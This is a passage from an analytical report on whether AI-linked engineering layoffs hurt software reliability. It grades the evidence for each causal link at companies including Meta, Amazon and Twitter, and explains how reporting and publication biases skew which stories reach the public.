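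Updating a payroll program after a change in the law would be a harder test, because an agent could no longer copy the right answer from the old program.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies had a good reason to publicise this project over a less successful one. That does not make the line counts or the dates wrong.

### How strong the evidence is at each link

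The grades below measure how well the evidence supports each link, not how much harm occurred. "Strong" means the people responsible confirmed the link or documents leave little doubt about it. "Moderate" means there is direct evidence but another explanation remains plausible. "Weak" means there is little evidence besides timing.

| | Investors to managers | Managers to teams | Teams to reliability |
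|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak. Some investors questioned AI spending, but Zuckerberg controls the votes. | Strong. Meta confirmed the plan and carried out the first cuts. | Moderate. Incidents rose, but the warnings began before the layoffs. |
| Amazon | Weak. Job cuts and AI spending happened at the same time. | Weak. Nothing shows that the cuts reached the affected teams. | Moderate for AI tools, based on one admitted incident. Weak for job cuts. |
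| Canva | None | Moderate. Canva announced the cuts, but not how they would change engineering. | None |
| Twitter | Strong. The new owner ordered the cuts. | Strong. About 80% of the staff left. | Moderate. Outages rose, but much else changed too. |
| Bun | None | None. The project was not a staff cut. | Early evidence that a small team can be enough |
| GitHub | None | None. The project was not a staff cut. | Early evidence that a small team can be enough |

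No company in the table has strong evidence for all three links. Twitter comes closest, but its cuts had nothing to do with AI. Block's shares jumped when it cut about 40% of its staff, but its evidence would be graded moderate at most for the first link, and it would get no grade yet for the third.

### Which stories reach the public

Failures attract more attention when they follow a layoff. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 software firms cut engineers in a given year, and that 10% of all firms suffer a major outage whether they made cuts or not. Then 30 of the firms that made cuts will have an outage, as will 70 of the others. Reporters will connect many of the 30 outages with the layoffs and treat the other 70 as ordinary technical trouble. Readers will see many stories in which an outage followed cuts, even though the cuts did not change the risk.

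Teams are more likely to write about their successes than their failures. They rarely publish an account of a project they dropped after three weeks, and a company that sells AI tools has even less reason to. Suppose 100 teams try to rewrite a large program with AI and 20 succeed. If half of the successful teams and only 5% of the others write about it, readers will find ten successes and four failures, and the success rate will appear to be 71% instead of 20%.

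The two biases do not cancel out, because they affect different kinds of work. The published failures mostly concern live services with hundreds of millions of users, while the published successes are mostly projects with a clear end and a reliable way to check the result. Much of the difference in outcome between Meta's incidents and Bun's rewrite could therefore come from the task rather than from management.

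Leaks also skew the evidence. The documents about Meta came out during a revolt, when employees who opposed the plan had the strongest motive to share them. An engineer whose pod was working well had little reason to contact a reporter. Large companies also have more employees who might leak and more journalists covering them, while a payroll software firm with 300 engineers could double its failure rate without any news coverage.

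Breach notices are less selective because the law in many places requires companies to file them. This is why the dates of the Instagram attacks are public and could be checked against the dates of the layoffs. But these laws generally cover leaks of personal data, and companies usually have no similar duty to report a six-hour outage at a shop or a payroll error. A fairer sample would include every software firm that announced engineering cuts in a given quarter, whether or not anything failed afterwards.
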